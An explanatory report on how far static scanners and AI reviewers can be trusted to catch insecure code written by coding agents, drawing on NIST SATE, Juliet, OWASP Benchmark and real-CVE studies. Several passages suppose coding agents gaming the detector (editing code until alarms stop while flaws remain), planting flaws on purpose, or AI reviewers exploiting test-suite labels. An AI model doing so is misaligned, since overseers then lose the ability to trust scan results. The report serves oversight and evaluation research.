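# How far automated detectors of insecure code can be trusted on code written by AI agents

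## What these detectors do and how their accuracy is measured

An automated detector of insecure code is a program that examines other software and reports places where an attacker could misuse it. The oldest kind is the scanner, or static analyzer, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, which checks source code against a set of rules without running it. More recently, developers have begun to use language models as AI reviewers, which read code and judge its security. Both kinds matter more now because of coding agents, AI systems that write, edit and run code over many steps with little human input. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so whoever is responsible for the code has to decide how far to trust a detector that reports no problems.

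Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Engineers still had to approve that code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change at Meta more than doubled in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk changes automatically and has merged more than 331,000 of them.

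Where people still review code, many do it less thoroughly than they would like. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of the few hundred who answered the question, 47% said that since AI began writing code they more often reviewed changes less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined activity records from 718 firms and found that after a firm adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. For some changes, the detector is now the only close check before the code goes live.

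### How a scanner works

A scanner first parses the code into a tree of statements and expressions. Many scanners then use the tree to build other structures, such as a graph of the order in which statements can run and a graph of which functions call which. The scanner applies its rules to these structures. The simplest rules match patterns, such as a call to an obsolete encryption function or a password written directly into the source. A pattern rule can be applied to a single line without analyzing the rest of the program.

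Other flaws spread over several lines. Suppose an online shop lets a visitor look up orders by name, using this Python code:

```
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The program pastes the visitor's text into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types fragments of SQL instead of a name to change what the command does and, for instance, read everyone's orders. No line here is wrong by itself. Programs routinely read visitors' input and query databases, so a rule that flagged every database call would raise so many false alarms that the real flaws would be hard to find.

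Scanners deal with this using taint analysis, which follows data through the program. The rule lists sources, where untrusted data comes in, and sinks, where it could do harm. In the example, the scanner marks `name` as tainted because it comes from a web request. The second line joins `name` to other text, so `query` becomes tainted too. The third line passes `query` to a sink, the database call, and the scanner raises an alarm because nothing has made the text safe. The usual fix is to give the database a fixed command with a placeholder and pass the name separately. This removes both the flaw and the alarm, because the visitor's text never becomes part of the command.

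*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static security analyzers from papers published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 169 track the flow of data, mostly by taint analysis, and 40 match patterns. Taint analysis depends on its lists of sources, sinks and functions that clean input, and on how far it can follow the data. A scanner will raise a false alarm if it does not recognise a project's own function for cleaning input, and it will miss flaws that run through a source or sink that its rules omit. Of the analyzers surveyed, 53 follow data only inside a single function and ignore or approximate what happens in the functions it calls.

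### Why a missing check is harder to see

Suppose the programmer has fixed the query, and the shop has a second page that shows an order by its number. The page checks that the visitor is logged in but not that the order belongs to them, so any customer can see any other customer's order. The flaw is a missing check rather than an error in any existing line of code.

A rule can describe a dangerous call in advance because the call looks much the same in every program. But the check a given line needs depends on who the shop allows to see what, and the code may not show that. For example, the code that fetches a product is almost identical to the code that fetches an order, though anyone may see a product and not everyone may see an order. The check may also be elsewhere, in a framework setting or in a wrapper around a whole part of the site. A rule that flagged every lookup without a check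 beside it would therefore produce many false alarms.

Some scanners do look for missing checks. According to Hermann and colleagues, they often test whether a program checks permissions before it accesses a sensitive resource. To do this, a scanner must be able to tell which resources are sensitive. The survey lists 12 analyzers for improper access control in general, compared with 44 for injection.

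### AI reviewers and tests that run the code

An AI reviewer doesn't need a separate rule for each flaw. It can in principle work out from the names and the surrounding code that orders have owners and that this page ignores them, but how reliably models do this has to be tested. Meta's RADAR includes such a reviewer. According to Adams and colleagues, the model sorts the parts of a change into safe kinds, such as removing dead code, and risky kinds, such as a possible SQL injection or a way around a login. It accepts the change only if every part is of a safe kind and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

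AI reviewers are already routine. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 93% of developers had seen an AI review bot comment on a change they were reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored that survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Self-review is a concern because an agent that forgot a check when it wrote the code may overlook the gap again when it reviews it.

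An executable security test runs the program and checks whether a specific misuse succeeds. For the shop, a test would log in as one customer, ask for another customer's order, and fail the program if the order came back. If the test is correct, a failure is close to proof that the program is vulnerable. A pass shows only that the misuses someone thought to test did not succeed. The program also has to run, so this method can't be used on many of the code fragments that researchers have tested scanners on.

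### What counts as a hit

Two public catalogues supply the names for flaws. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, lists types of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) and improper authorization (CWE-285), which covers the shop's second flaw. The CVE list records known vulnerabilities in specific products. For instance, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw disclosed in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. A scanner may have a rule for a CWE and still miss a CVE of that type because the bug takes a form the rule does not describe.

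No scanner covers the whole CWE catalogue. The analyzers in the survey by Hermann and colleagues detect 161 CWEs between them, but only 2.75 each on average. These are research tools, and many were built for a single problem. General-purpose scanners such as CodeQL have rules for far more CWEs but still omit many.

Scoring a detector requires ground truth, a set of labels that mark each program as flawed or sound and are assumed to be correct. Some experimenters plant flaws on purpose, which produces a synthetic test suite. Others start from CVE records, ask experts to read the code, or run executable tests. All of these methods mislabel some programs, and those errors carry over into the detector's score.

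Four rates describe the result. Recall is the share of flawed programs that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are flawed. The base rate is the share of all programs that are flawed, and it depends on the code and its author, not on the detector.

Published evaluations often leave these rates out. In the papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, 182 evaluations showed only that the tool could find flaws, and at most counted them. Precision appears in 43 papers, recall in 39 and the false alarm rate in only 9. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is missing labels. Evaluators can estimate precision by checking each alarm, but to measure recall they also need to know about the flaws the detector missed.

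The same detector can also have quite different recalls on the same code, depending on what counts as catching a flaw. An experimenter may count a flawed program as caught if the detector reports anything in it, or may require the right type of flaw at the right line. Under the first rule, a detector gets credit for flagging something harmless even if it misses the real flaw.

### How likely a clean program is to be flawed

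An overseer who has just seen a clean scan wants to know a fifth quantity, the residual risk: the chance that a program is flawed given that the detector reported nothing. It follows from three of the rates. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. A share p of all programs is flawed, and the detector misses a fraction 1 − r of those, so flawed programs with a clean result make up p(1 − r) of the total. A share 1 − p is sound, and the detector correctly passes a fraction 1 − f of those. Dividing the flawed clean programs by all the clean ones gives

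residual risk = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Take 100 programs, a base rate of 40%, a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Sound | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detector flags 26 programs, 20 of them correctly, so its precision is 77%. Of the 74 programs it passes, 20 are flawed, so a program that passes still has a 27% chance of being flawed (the residual risk), compared with 40% before the scan.

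An alarm from this detector is much stronger evidence than a clean result. Before the scan, the odds that a program is flawed are 40 to 60. An alarm multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false alarm rate (r/f), here five. A clean result multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f), here 0.56. If recall and false alarm rate were equal, both factors would be one and the detector would provide no information, however many alarms it raised.

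Precision and residual risk both depend on the base rate, the share of programs that are flawed. If the same detector is run on 1,000 programs of which only 50 are flawed, it flags 25 of the flawed ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Precision drops from 77% to 21%, while the residual risk is 2.8%. A precision figure from one collection of code is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different share of flaws, and a low residual risk may be due more to a careful author than to a good detector.

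### Three questions, and two uses of the answer

Three questions apply to any experiment on detectors. How likely is code to be flawed when the detector reports nothing? How likely is a flaw it reports to be real? Do the answers still hold once somebody writes or chooses code to satisfy the detector?

The table gives the answers to the first two questions for its imaginary detector. For the third, suppose that a coding agent has to revise the 26 flagged programs until the detector no longer flags them. If the agent repairs the 20 flawed ones, all 100 programs scan clean and 20 still have flaws, a residual risk of 20%. If its revisions remove the alarms but leave the flaws, all 100 scan clean and 40 have flaws. The residual risk then equals the base rate of 40%, so the scan is worthless. The overseer sees the same report in both cases. The formula's 27% applies to neither, because it uses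 a recall and a false alarm rate measured on code written without regard to the detector.

An overseer can also use a detector's results as evidence about either the code or the agent that wrote it. A residual risk of 27% may be far too high when deciding whether to merge one program. But even a mediocre detector can help estimate how often an agent writes insecure code, although it can't identify which of the unflagged programs are insecure. The share of programs flagged equals pr + (1 − p)f. If the detector flags 26% of an agent's programs, and its recall and false alarm rate are 50% and 10% as before, then p = (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10), or 40%. The standard error of this estimate is about 11 percentage points with 100 programs and about one point with 10,000.

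This calculation assumes that the detector's recall is the same for every agent, which may well be false. Most scanners would make an agent that rarely writes injection flaws but often forgets permission checks look safer than one with the opposite habits. An alarm also doesn't show why the flaw is there. A careless agent can write the same line of code as one that planted the flaw deliberately, so an overseer worried about deliberate flaws needs evidence from outside the scan.

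Meta's system, RADAR, relies on both kinds of evidence. It checks individual changes and keeps a record for each runbook, a preset instruction that tells Meta's coding agent to do a particular kind of job. Adams and colleagues explain that before a runbook's changes can merge automatically, the runbook must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident, with few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers. If two runbooks make identical changes, RADAR will block the one with a history of reversals and let the other proceed. Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but RADAR selects low-risk changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to its checks. A runbook's record can also miss security flaws. A crash or a reversal shows up within days, but a flaw that no attacker has yet used can stay in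 production for years without being recorded.

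## NIST's tests of planted bugs and bugs that were already there

Measuring a scanner's recall requires a complete list of the flaws in the code, and such a list seldom exists for real programs. Synthetic test suites come with one, so a script can check a scanner's output against it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public trials of scanners, called Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATEs), since 2008. Makers run their scanners on programs that NIST supplies, and NIST analyses the output. According to *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions*, an article by the NIST team, an ideal test set has realistic code, enough flaws for statistics, and ground truth. Each kind of test code the team had used offered only two of these three properties. Large production programs are realistic and contain many flaws, but nobody knows where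 they all are. Programs with published CVEs are realistic and have known flaws, but too few for statistics. Synthetic suites have many known flaws, but their code is much simpler than real software.

### Juliet

The largest synthetic suite in NIST's archive is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency first released in 2010. *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite* (Black, 2018) counts 64,099 test cases in C and C++ and 28,886 in Java, covering more than 100 types of error. Each test case has one "bad" function that contains a flaw and one or more "good" functions that do similar work without it. The same flaw appears in many standard arrangements, such as inside a branch whose condition is always true or spread over several files. A tester can therefore see which arrangements a scanner fails on.

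One bad function reads a number and adds one to it:

```
fscanf(stdin, "%d", &data);
int result = data + 1;
```

If the number is already the largest the variable can hold, the sum doesn't fit, which is called an integer overflow. One good function checks the size of the number before adding. Another discards the input and sets `data` to 2, which removes the overflow, but no programmer would fix a real program that way. Black found such constants in the good code of thousands of test cases. They make the test easier because a scanner can tell the good function from the bad one by detecting that no input arrives.

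Even so, Juliet was hard for most scanners. In the fifth exposition, eight scanners for C and C++ found between 2% and 56% of the Juliet flaws of the types they covered. The scanner that found 56% covered only 9% of Juliet's flaw types, while the one with the broadest coverage covered 42% of the types and found a quarter of the flaws of those types. According to the NIST team, scanners generally found a larger share of the flaws in Juliet than of the published CVEs in two real programs, though one scanner did better on the CVEs. The scanners also raised fewer false alarms on Juliet than on production code.

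### How the sixth exposition worked

For SATE VI, NIST planted bugs in real programs to try to get all three properties at once. The project ran from 2018 to 2023, and the scanners date from its first two years. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a main track with 15 participants, including commercial products such as Coverity and Fortify and free ones such as Clang and Infer. Eleven analysed C programs and seven analysed Java. The published results replace their names with letters, A to K for C and L to R for Java.

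| Program | Language | Existing bugs | Planted bugs | Who or what planted them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wireshark, a network traffic analyzer | C | 49 | 26 | NIST staff, with software to suggest places |
| SQLite, a database engine | C | 0 | 30 | An automatic bug injector |
| DARPA challenge programs | C | 0 | over 370 | The programs' own authors |
| DSpace, a document repository | Java | 18 | 12 | NIST staff, with software to suggest places |
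| Sakai, a learning management system | Java | 0 | 30 | NIST staff, with software to suggest places |

One summary table in the report lists 9 existing and 4 planted bugs for DSpace, but the text and all the results use 18 and 12. The DARPA programs come from a 2016 contest that the US military's research agency ran between automatic defence systems. They were written from scratch to contain vulnerabilities.

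The existing Wireshark bugs came from the project's public bug tracker. NIST wanted the planted bugs to use the program's own data, look like a human programmer's work and show up only on a narrow range of inputs. They also had to avoid interfering with each other, because if one bug always crashes the program before another can run, a scanner may stop at the first and never reach the second. NIST therefore chose functions that the program rarely called. After planting each bug, the staff checked that the inputs for the earlier bugs still triggered them.

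Analysts recorded the steps that led to each bug, and they credited a scanner only for a warning that described the bug at one of those steps. A warning that only hinted at the problem didn't count. The analysts examined only warnings related to the known bugs, so the exposition gives no precision or false alarm rate for the rest of the code.

### The discrimination rate

A scanner can get high recall by flagging everything that looks risky. To detect this, NIST also supplied fixed versions of most of the programs. A scanner "discriminates" a bug if it flags the buggy version and doesn't flag the same spot in the fixed one. The discrimination rate is the share of all bugs that the scanner discriminates, so it can never exceed recall.

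The DSpace bugs are all cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker's code run in another visitor's browser. Scanner P flagged all 30, a recall of 100%, but it also flagged 26 of the 30 fixed versions, so its discrimination rate was only 13%. Scanner O flagged 26 of the bugs and none of the 26 matching fixes, so it scored 87% on both measures. Scanner P found more of the bugs, but its alarms are little help in telling whether code is flawed.

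The discrimination measure depends on how realistic the fixes are. In Sakai, the planted SQL injection bugs used one database function and the fixed versions used another, so a scanner could tell them apart without checking whether the program had cleaned its input. In SQLite, 14 of the fixes put the flawed code behind a condition that could never be true. Delaitre and colleagues call Sakai's discrimination results inconclusive and warn against drawing any conclusions from SQLite.

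### What the scanners found

Three of the 11 C scanners found none of the known bugs in any C program. On Wireshark, the other eight had an average recall of 16%. Their discrimination rates ranged from 8% to 20% and averaged 14%, so most of their correct alarms disappeared once the bug was fixed. The best, scanner C, found 17 of the 75 bugs.

The same eight scanners did worse on the DARPA programs, where NIST checked a sample of 111 bugs. Recall ranged from 1% to 13%. Scanner C, which led on Wireshark, found only 5 of the bugs, while scanners E and H found 14 each. The DARPA programs manage memory and text with their own functions, and the scanners' makers may not have had time to configure their tools for these functions. There is no discrimination rate because the participants did not receive fixed versions of the programs.

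The Java scanners did much better. Those that supported the relevant type of flaw found 7% to 100% of the bugs in DSpace and 50% to 67% of those in Sakai. Delaitre and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to simpler code. The type of bug probably helped too, since taint analysis was designed to find flaws like cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

In Wireshark, the average discrimination rate was 33% for initialization errors, where a program uses a variable before giving it a proper value, and 22% for pointer errors, where it uses an invalid memory address. The rate was 10% for calculation errors and 7% for buffer errors, where the program reads or writes outside a block of memory. Buffer errors were also the most common type, at 44 of the 75 bugs. Some bugs belong to more than one type.

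Complexity made an even bigger difference. NIST's analysts typically rated a bug's complexity as low if it lay within a single function, and as medium or higher if it involved several. They reserved "extreme" for bugs whose presence no analysis can be guaranteed to determine. Averaged over the eight scanners, recall on Wireshark was 50% for low-complexity bugs, 9% for medium, 6% for high and 1% for extreme. On the DARPA programs, the corresponding averages were 17%, 4%, 1% and 0%.

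Running a second scanner helps only if it finds bugs the first one missed. Scanners E, F and H each found every Wireshark bug that scanner G found, so running G alongside any of them would add no Wireshark bugs. On Sakai, scanners O and R each found 20 of the 30 bugs, and together they found nearly all 30.

### Planted bugs were easier to find

Wireshark allows a direct comparison because the same scanners analysed both planted bugs and bugs that were already there. The table leaves out the three scanners that found nothing.

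| Scanner | Recall, existing bugs | Recall, planted bugs | Discrimination, existing bugs | Discrimination, planted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% | 14% | 31% |
| B | 16% | 19% | 12% | 15% |
| K | 10% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% | 4% | 19% |
| E | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Average | 9% | 29% | 6% | 27% |

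On average, the scanners found planted bugs about three times as often as existing ones. They also ranked differently on the two kinds of bugs. Scanner F was the best at finding planted bugs but found only one of the 49 existing ones. Scanners B and K were the worst on planted bugs but among the best on existing ones.

Delaitre and colleagues attribute part of the gap to complexity. Ten of the 26 planted bugs were of low complexity, compared with 6 of the 49 existing ones. Another ten planted bugs were of extreme complexity, and nine of those used one pattern that NIST later judged nearly impossible to recognise without running the program. Excluding those ten raises average recall on the planted bugs to 47%.

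Complexity ratings account for less than half of the gap in recall between planted and existing bugs. If recall depended only on the rating, the averages above would predict 13% on existing bugs and 21% on planted ones, but the actual figures were 9% and 29%. The rest of the gap came mostly from pointer and initialization errors. Five scanners found at least four of the seven planted initialization errors, while only two found any of the four existing ones. Calculation errors showed the reverse pattern. Five scanners found at least one of the eight existing bugs, and none found any of the four planted ones. Planted bugs can therefore make a scanner look worse as well as better, depending on which bugs the experimenter chose to plant.

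Another likely reason is that the existing bugs had already survived Wireshark's own checks before release, whereas nobody had tried to remove the planted ones. If so, a scanner might find a larger share of the flaws in new code from a coding agent than of Wireshark's existing bugs, because the new code hasn't been through those checks. The exposition didn't test this, as it included no AI-written code.

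The gap in recall has a large effect on the risk that remains after a program passes a scan. Suppose that 40% of programs are flawed, each flawed program has one bug, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. With scanner F's recall on planted bugs, a program that passes has a 28% chance of being flawed. With its recall on existing bugs, the chance is just under 40%, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the scan. Scanner C, the best on existing bugs, would lower the chance to 35%. Any false alarms would raise these figures.

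The same effect appeared in DSpace, but it was milder. Most scanners found existing and planted bugs at similar rates, but scanner N found 75% of the planted bugs and 22% of the existing ones. Discrimination was usually higher on the planted bugs, which all had low complexity.

Maroneze (2019), a participant, reports in *SATE VI Workshop* that the automatically planted bugs were less varied than one might expect, although they separated the stronger scanners from the weaker ones. Another participant at the workshop pointed out that the SQLite bugs came from five templates. A scanner that recognises a template can find it wherever it appears, so 30 bugs from five templates provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones.

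Delaitre and colleagues still conclude that static analysis is useful for finding real security bugs in large programs. A correct alarm is worth having even from a scanner that misses most other bugs. They warn against using the results to rank products, and advise potential users to test scanners on their own code first. The scanners ranked in a different order on Wireshark than on the DARPA programs, which supports that advice.

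### Scanners that promise to miss nothing

A separate track tested sound analyzers, scanners that use mathematical reasoning instead of rules of thumb. NIST calls an analyzer sound if every definite finding it makes is correct. It may leave a case undecided, but it may never report flawed code as safe. The two analyzers in this track, Astrée and Frama-C, check C programs and raise an alarm wherever they can't rule out an error.

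For example, an analyzer can work out a range that is certain to include every value a variable might take. If a program uses the variable to pick an item from a list of ten and the range is 0 to 9, the access is safe. If the range is 0 to 12, the analyzer raises an alarm, even though the variable may never reach 10. Such an analyzer can raise false alarms, but if it raises no alarm, the program is proven free of the errors it covers. For those errors, its recall is 100% and the residual risk is zero.

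The guarantee covers errors such as arithmetic overflow, division by zero, access outside a buffer, invalid pointers, uninitialized variables and faulty release of memory, but not everything that makes code insecure. *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3* (Maroneze, 2018) lists three types of weakness, including one misuse of encryption, that Frama-C's analysis does not consider because they cause no error when the program runs. The online shop page that shows customers each other's orders also runs without error, so a proof that no run-time error can occur would not reveal the missing check.

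A sound analyzer also needs an exact description of the computer the program will run on, including how many bits an integer has, and accurate models of the library functions the program calls. If the description is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the program that will actually run. NIST's staff needed three or four full days, with help from the analyzers' makers, to get the analyzers to report the errors the staff were interested in. Black adds in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* that many types of weakness have no formal description, so an analyzer can't prove that code is free of them.

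NIST ran Astrée and Frama-C on the C programs in Juliet. It compared their alarms with 18,954 known bug locations for Astrée and 18,826 for Frama-C, and concluded that neither had missed any. A single wrong finding would have disqualified an analyzer. NIST left out test cases that an analyzer did not support or that covered errors it did not check for. The analyzers also had to give a definite answer for at least 75% of the places where a bug could have occurred. NIST did not count all of those places, so it could only estimate that the analyzers met this requirement.

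Maroneze, a member of the Frama-C team, also published false alarm figures. On tests covering 29 CWEs, Frama-C gave the right answer 44,668 times, raised 751 false alarms and missed nothing. Each flawed program has a sound counterpart, so about 3% of the sound programs drew a false alarm. Before the tests, the team chose settings for Juliet and corrected some of its programs, so this is probably close to the best case. Neither analyzer took part in the Wireshark test, so there are no false alarm figures for them there.

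### Errors in the answer key

When NIST first compared the analyzers' alarms with Juliet's list of known bugs, it usually found thousands of mismatches. Some came from different conventions, such as which line to report for a bug that involves several, but thousands came from mistakes in the list. The list gave wrong locations for some bugs, omitted others and still included 72 that an earlier revision had removed. In 38 test cases, the function that was supposed to be correct was wrong.

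An ordinary scanner would probably not have exposed these mistakes, because when a scanner misses three quarters of the bugs, one more miss looks like the scanner's fault. A sound analyzer is supposed to miss nothing, so every apparent miss needs an explanation. However, NIST corrected the answers after seeing the output of the analyzers it was testing. Others can check its reasons in the code, but the perfect score depends partly on NIST's judgement of which mismatches to excuse.

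Errors in the labels matter more now that researchers also use Juliet to train and test machine-learning detectors. *ROMEO* (Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner, 2021) turned Juliet into about 168,000 labelled examples and described its labels as correct "almost by definition". The labels came from function names, which avoids the errors in NIST's list but still mislabels the flawed functions that are named as good.

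Brust and colleagues also found that function names in Juliet can reveal which code is flawed. Many end in "good" or "bad", so a model can learn to rely on the name instead of looking for the flaw. They replaced the names with random ones and removed duplicates, since a model may otherwise see the same program in both training and testing. Duplicates made up under 3% of the examples in one version of their data, but an earlier study that simplified the code more heavily had found 90%.

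An AI reviewer could exploit these clues without any special training. Juliet's source code contains comments that mark the flaw and the fix, which a scanner ignores but a language model reads. Even if the names and comments were removed, a model may have seen the suite in training, because it has been public since 2010. One possible remedy is to generate a new set of tests for each user, which Black said in 2018 the National Security Agency planned to do. This would give makers less reason to tune their scanners to a fixed suite.

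Delaitre and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models could write more realistic test programs than Juliet's templates do, and produce versions of the same program that differ in complexity. Researchers have since compared Java scanners on the OWASP Benchmark, another artificial suite, and on 165 real vulnerabilities. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had AI systems search real software for planted vulnerabilities. NIST's archive now marks one package of Juliet's C and C++ tests, *Juliet C/C++ 1.3 with extra support*, as deprecated. NIST keeps it available for repeating old experiments but advises against using it in new ones.

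## Java scanners on an artificial test suite and on 165 real vulnerabilities

NIST's closest comparison of planted and existing bugs involved 75 bugs in Wireshark, a C program. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) made a similar but larger comparison in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, running seven Java scanners on 2,740 small artificial programs and on 165 real vulnerabilities. The scanner that scored best on the artificial programs found only one of the real vulnerabilities.

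### The two test sets

The artificial test suite is the OWASP Benchmark, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers. Of its 2,740 cases, 1,415 contain an exploitable flaw. The other 1,325 are safe controls that resemble flawed code. The flaws belong to 11 types in the CWE catalogue.

For the real set, Li and colleagues began with 680 open-source Java programs that had a published CVE and a known fix, and kept the 165 they could still build. Each entry has a vulnerable version and a patched one, with labels marking the methods (Java's name for functions) that contain the flaw. Three security experts from a partner company checked the labels. The work took more than 16 person-months, which helps explain why such collections are rare.

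Of the 165 vulnerabilities, 38 are in jackson-databind, a widely used Java library, and no scanner found any of them. Leaving them out would multiply every detection rate by about 1.3, but the best scanner would still find only 17% of the rest.

The seven scanners came from a list of 161 that support Java. To qualify, a scanner had to be free, maintained, usable from the command line and documented well enough to show which flaws its rules cover. Horusec and Insider match patterns in the code. CodeQL, Contrast, Semgrep, SonarQube and SpotBugs (with the FindSecurityBugs security plug-in) also analyse how data and control move through a program.

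### High scores on one test, low scores on the other

On the OWASP Benchmark, each scanner received an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score lies between the two rates, closer to the lower one. Nobody knows how many other flaws the real programs contain, so for those programs the researchers counted only how many of the 165 known flaws each scanner found. Under their loosest rule, any alarm in a file containing the flaw counted as a hit. Under the strictest, the alarm had to be in the right method and have the right weakness type, and the researchers confirmed the match by hand.

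| Scanner | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | Real flaws found, loosest rule | Real flaws found, strictest rule | Of those, still flagged after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SpotBugs | 83% | 34 | 17 | 16 |
| Semgrep | 80% | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49% | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| Horusec | 30% | 57 | 21 | 6 |
| SonarQube | 27% | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| Insider | 14% | 29 | 4 | 4 |

The seven scanners' rankings on the artificial suite and on the real flaws are almost unrelated. Contrast came first on the suite, with an F1 of 84.4%, and last on the real flaws. Horusec found the most real flaws under the strictest rule but scored only 30% on the suite. SpotBugs came second on both tests. The results on real flaws also depend heavily on the rule used. Semgrep found the most under the loosest rule, but 51 of its 60 hits no longer counted under the strictest.

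Even Horusec found only 12.7% of the real flaws. All seven scanners together found 48 of the 165 and missed 117, or 70.9%. If 40% of programs had a flaw like these and the scanners never raised a false alarm, a program that passed all seven would still have a 32% chance of being flawed.

The scanners were not much better at finding severe flaws than less severe ones. Together they found 13 of the 40 high-severity flaws, 32 of the 120 medium-severity ones and 3 of the 5 low-severity ones.

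The F1 scores also need careful interpretation. A tool that flagged all 2,740 artificial programs would have a precision of 52%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 68%, which is higher than the F1 of four of the seven scanners. This comparison is rough because the researchers probably didn't count program by program, since Insider's published precision implies more false alarms than there are sound programs. *QASecClaw* (2026), which used the suite to test AI models that sort scanner alarms, reports that the OWASP project ranks tools mainly by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate. A tool that flags everything scores zero on this measure.

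The artificial suite also lacks some of the 37 types of weakness in the real set. For instance, it has no cases of improper access control, the class that includes the online shop's missing check. The real set has 14, of which the seven scanners together found three. But the gap in detection remains when the type of flaw is the same. SpotBugs and CodeQL found every artificial case of path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside its intended folder, but only about one in six of the real cases.

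### Alarms that remain after the fix

Li and colleagues also ran the scanners on the patched versions. SpotBugs had found 17 of the flaws, and it still flagged 16 of them after the developers had fixed the code. Its alarms pointed to the right code and the right kind of weakness, so they could have led a reviewer to the flaw. But if a coding agent had to revise its work until SpotBugs raised no alarm, a correct repair would usually not be enough.

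Horusec did better, with 6 of its 21 alarms remaining. In NIST's terms, it discriminated 15 of the 165 flaws, or 9%.

Combining scanners found more flaws but was no better at telling vulnerable code from fixed code. CodeQL, Horusec, SpotBugs and Semgrep together found 45 flaws, more than twice as many as Horusec alone, but they still raised an alarm for 30 of them after the fixes. The alarm stopped after the fix for the other 15, the same number as with Horusec alone.

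Horusec also includes a tool that checks a program's libraries against a list of known vulnerable versions. The tool identified another 49 of the CVEs, which Li and colleagues left out of Horusec's score because it does not analyse the program's own code. It is useful when a coding agent adds an outdated library, but it can't find a flaw that nobody has published.

### Why the scanners missed real flaws

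Three of the researchers compared the 117 missed flaws with the scanners' rules to find out why the scanners had missed them. Only three of the flaws (2.6%) had no rule in any scanner, although individual scanners lacked rules for up to ten (8.5%).

Depending on the scanner, 77% to 83% of the misses were flaws for which a rule existed but was too weak. Deserialization flaws were the largest group. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored or transmitted data, which is dangerous when an attacker controls the data. The scanners missed 52 of the 57 real flaws of this type. A basic rule can search for calls to Java's standard deserialization function, but detecting most of the real flaws also required tracing where the data came from and in what order the code ran.

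The remaining 14.5% were hard for any static analysis to detect. One flaw let an attacker use up a server's resources. To detect it, a scanner would have to work out how large a number could become as it passed through loops and branches. The study reports 24 flaws in this group, but 14.5% of 117 is 17, and the three shares add up to 100% only if the group has 17 flaws.

These results show that a scanner's list of supported weaknesses is a poor guide to what it will find. CodeQL had rules for the types of weakness behind 140 of the real vulnerabilities but found only 11 of those vulnerabilities (7.9%). Contrast had rules for the types behind 113 and found one.

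### Path traversal in one method and in two

One of the OWASP Benchmark's path traversal cases, slightly simplified, takes a value from a visitor's cookie and uses it to open a file:

```
String param = cookie.getValue();
String fileName = TEST_DIR + param;
new FileOutputStream(fileName);
```

The source, the sink and everything between them are in one method, so taint analysis of that method alone can follow the cookie's value to the file.

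CVE-2018-9159, one of the real flaws, has a different structure. Its code, also simplified, spreads the same steps over two methods of a class:

```
ClassPathResource(String path) {
    this.path = cleanPath(path);
}

URL getURL() {
    return classLoader.getResource(this.path);
}
```

The first method receives a path and stores it in a field, a variable that belongs to the object. The second reads the field and looks up the file. Neither method calls the other, and the program may run a lot of other code between them. The scanner must recognise that the path can come from a visitor, even though the request arrives elsewhere in the program, and that the second method reads the value the first one stored.

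Even a scanner that makes this connection must still determine whether `cleanPath` makes the path safe. The function tidies the path, but not thoroughly enough to keep an attacker inside the intended folder. A scanner that treats any cleaned value as safe will miss the flaw. One that does not account for cleaning at all will find the flaw, but will keep reporting it after somebody has replaced the function with a better one. Li and colleagues describe a default CodeQL rule for path traversal that made the first mistake by treating a path as safe after any kind of check.

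### Real vulnerabilities in C programs

Scanners for C also miss many real flaws. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, 2023) tested six scanners, one of them commercial, on 192 real vulnerabilities in programs such as OpenSSL and SQLite. The commercial scanner did best, but it missed 47% of the flaws when any alarm in an affected function counted as a hit, and 70% when the alarm also had to name the right class of weakness. It missed 80% when it had to flag every affected function with the right class.

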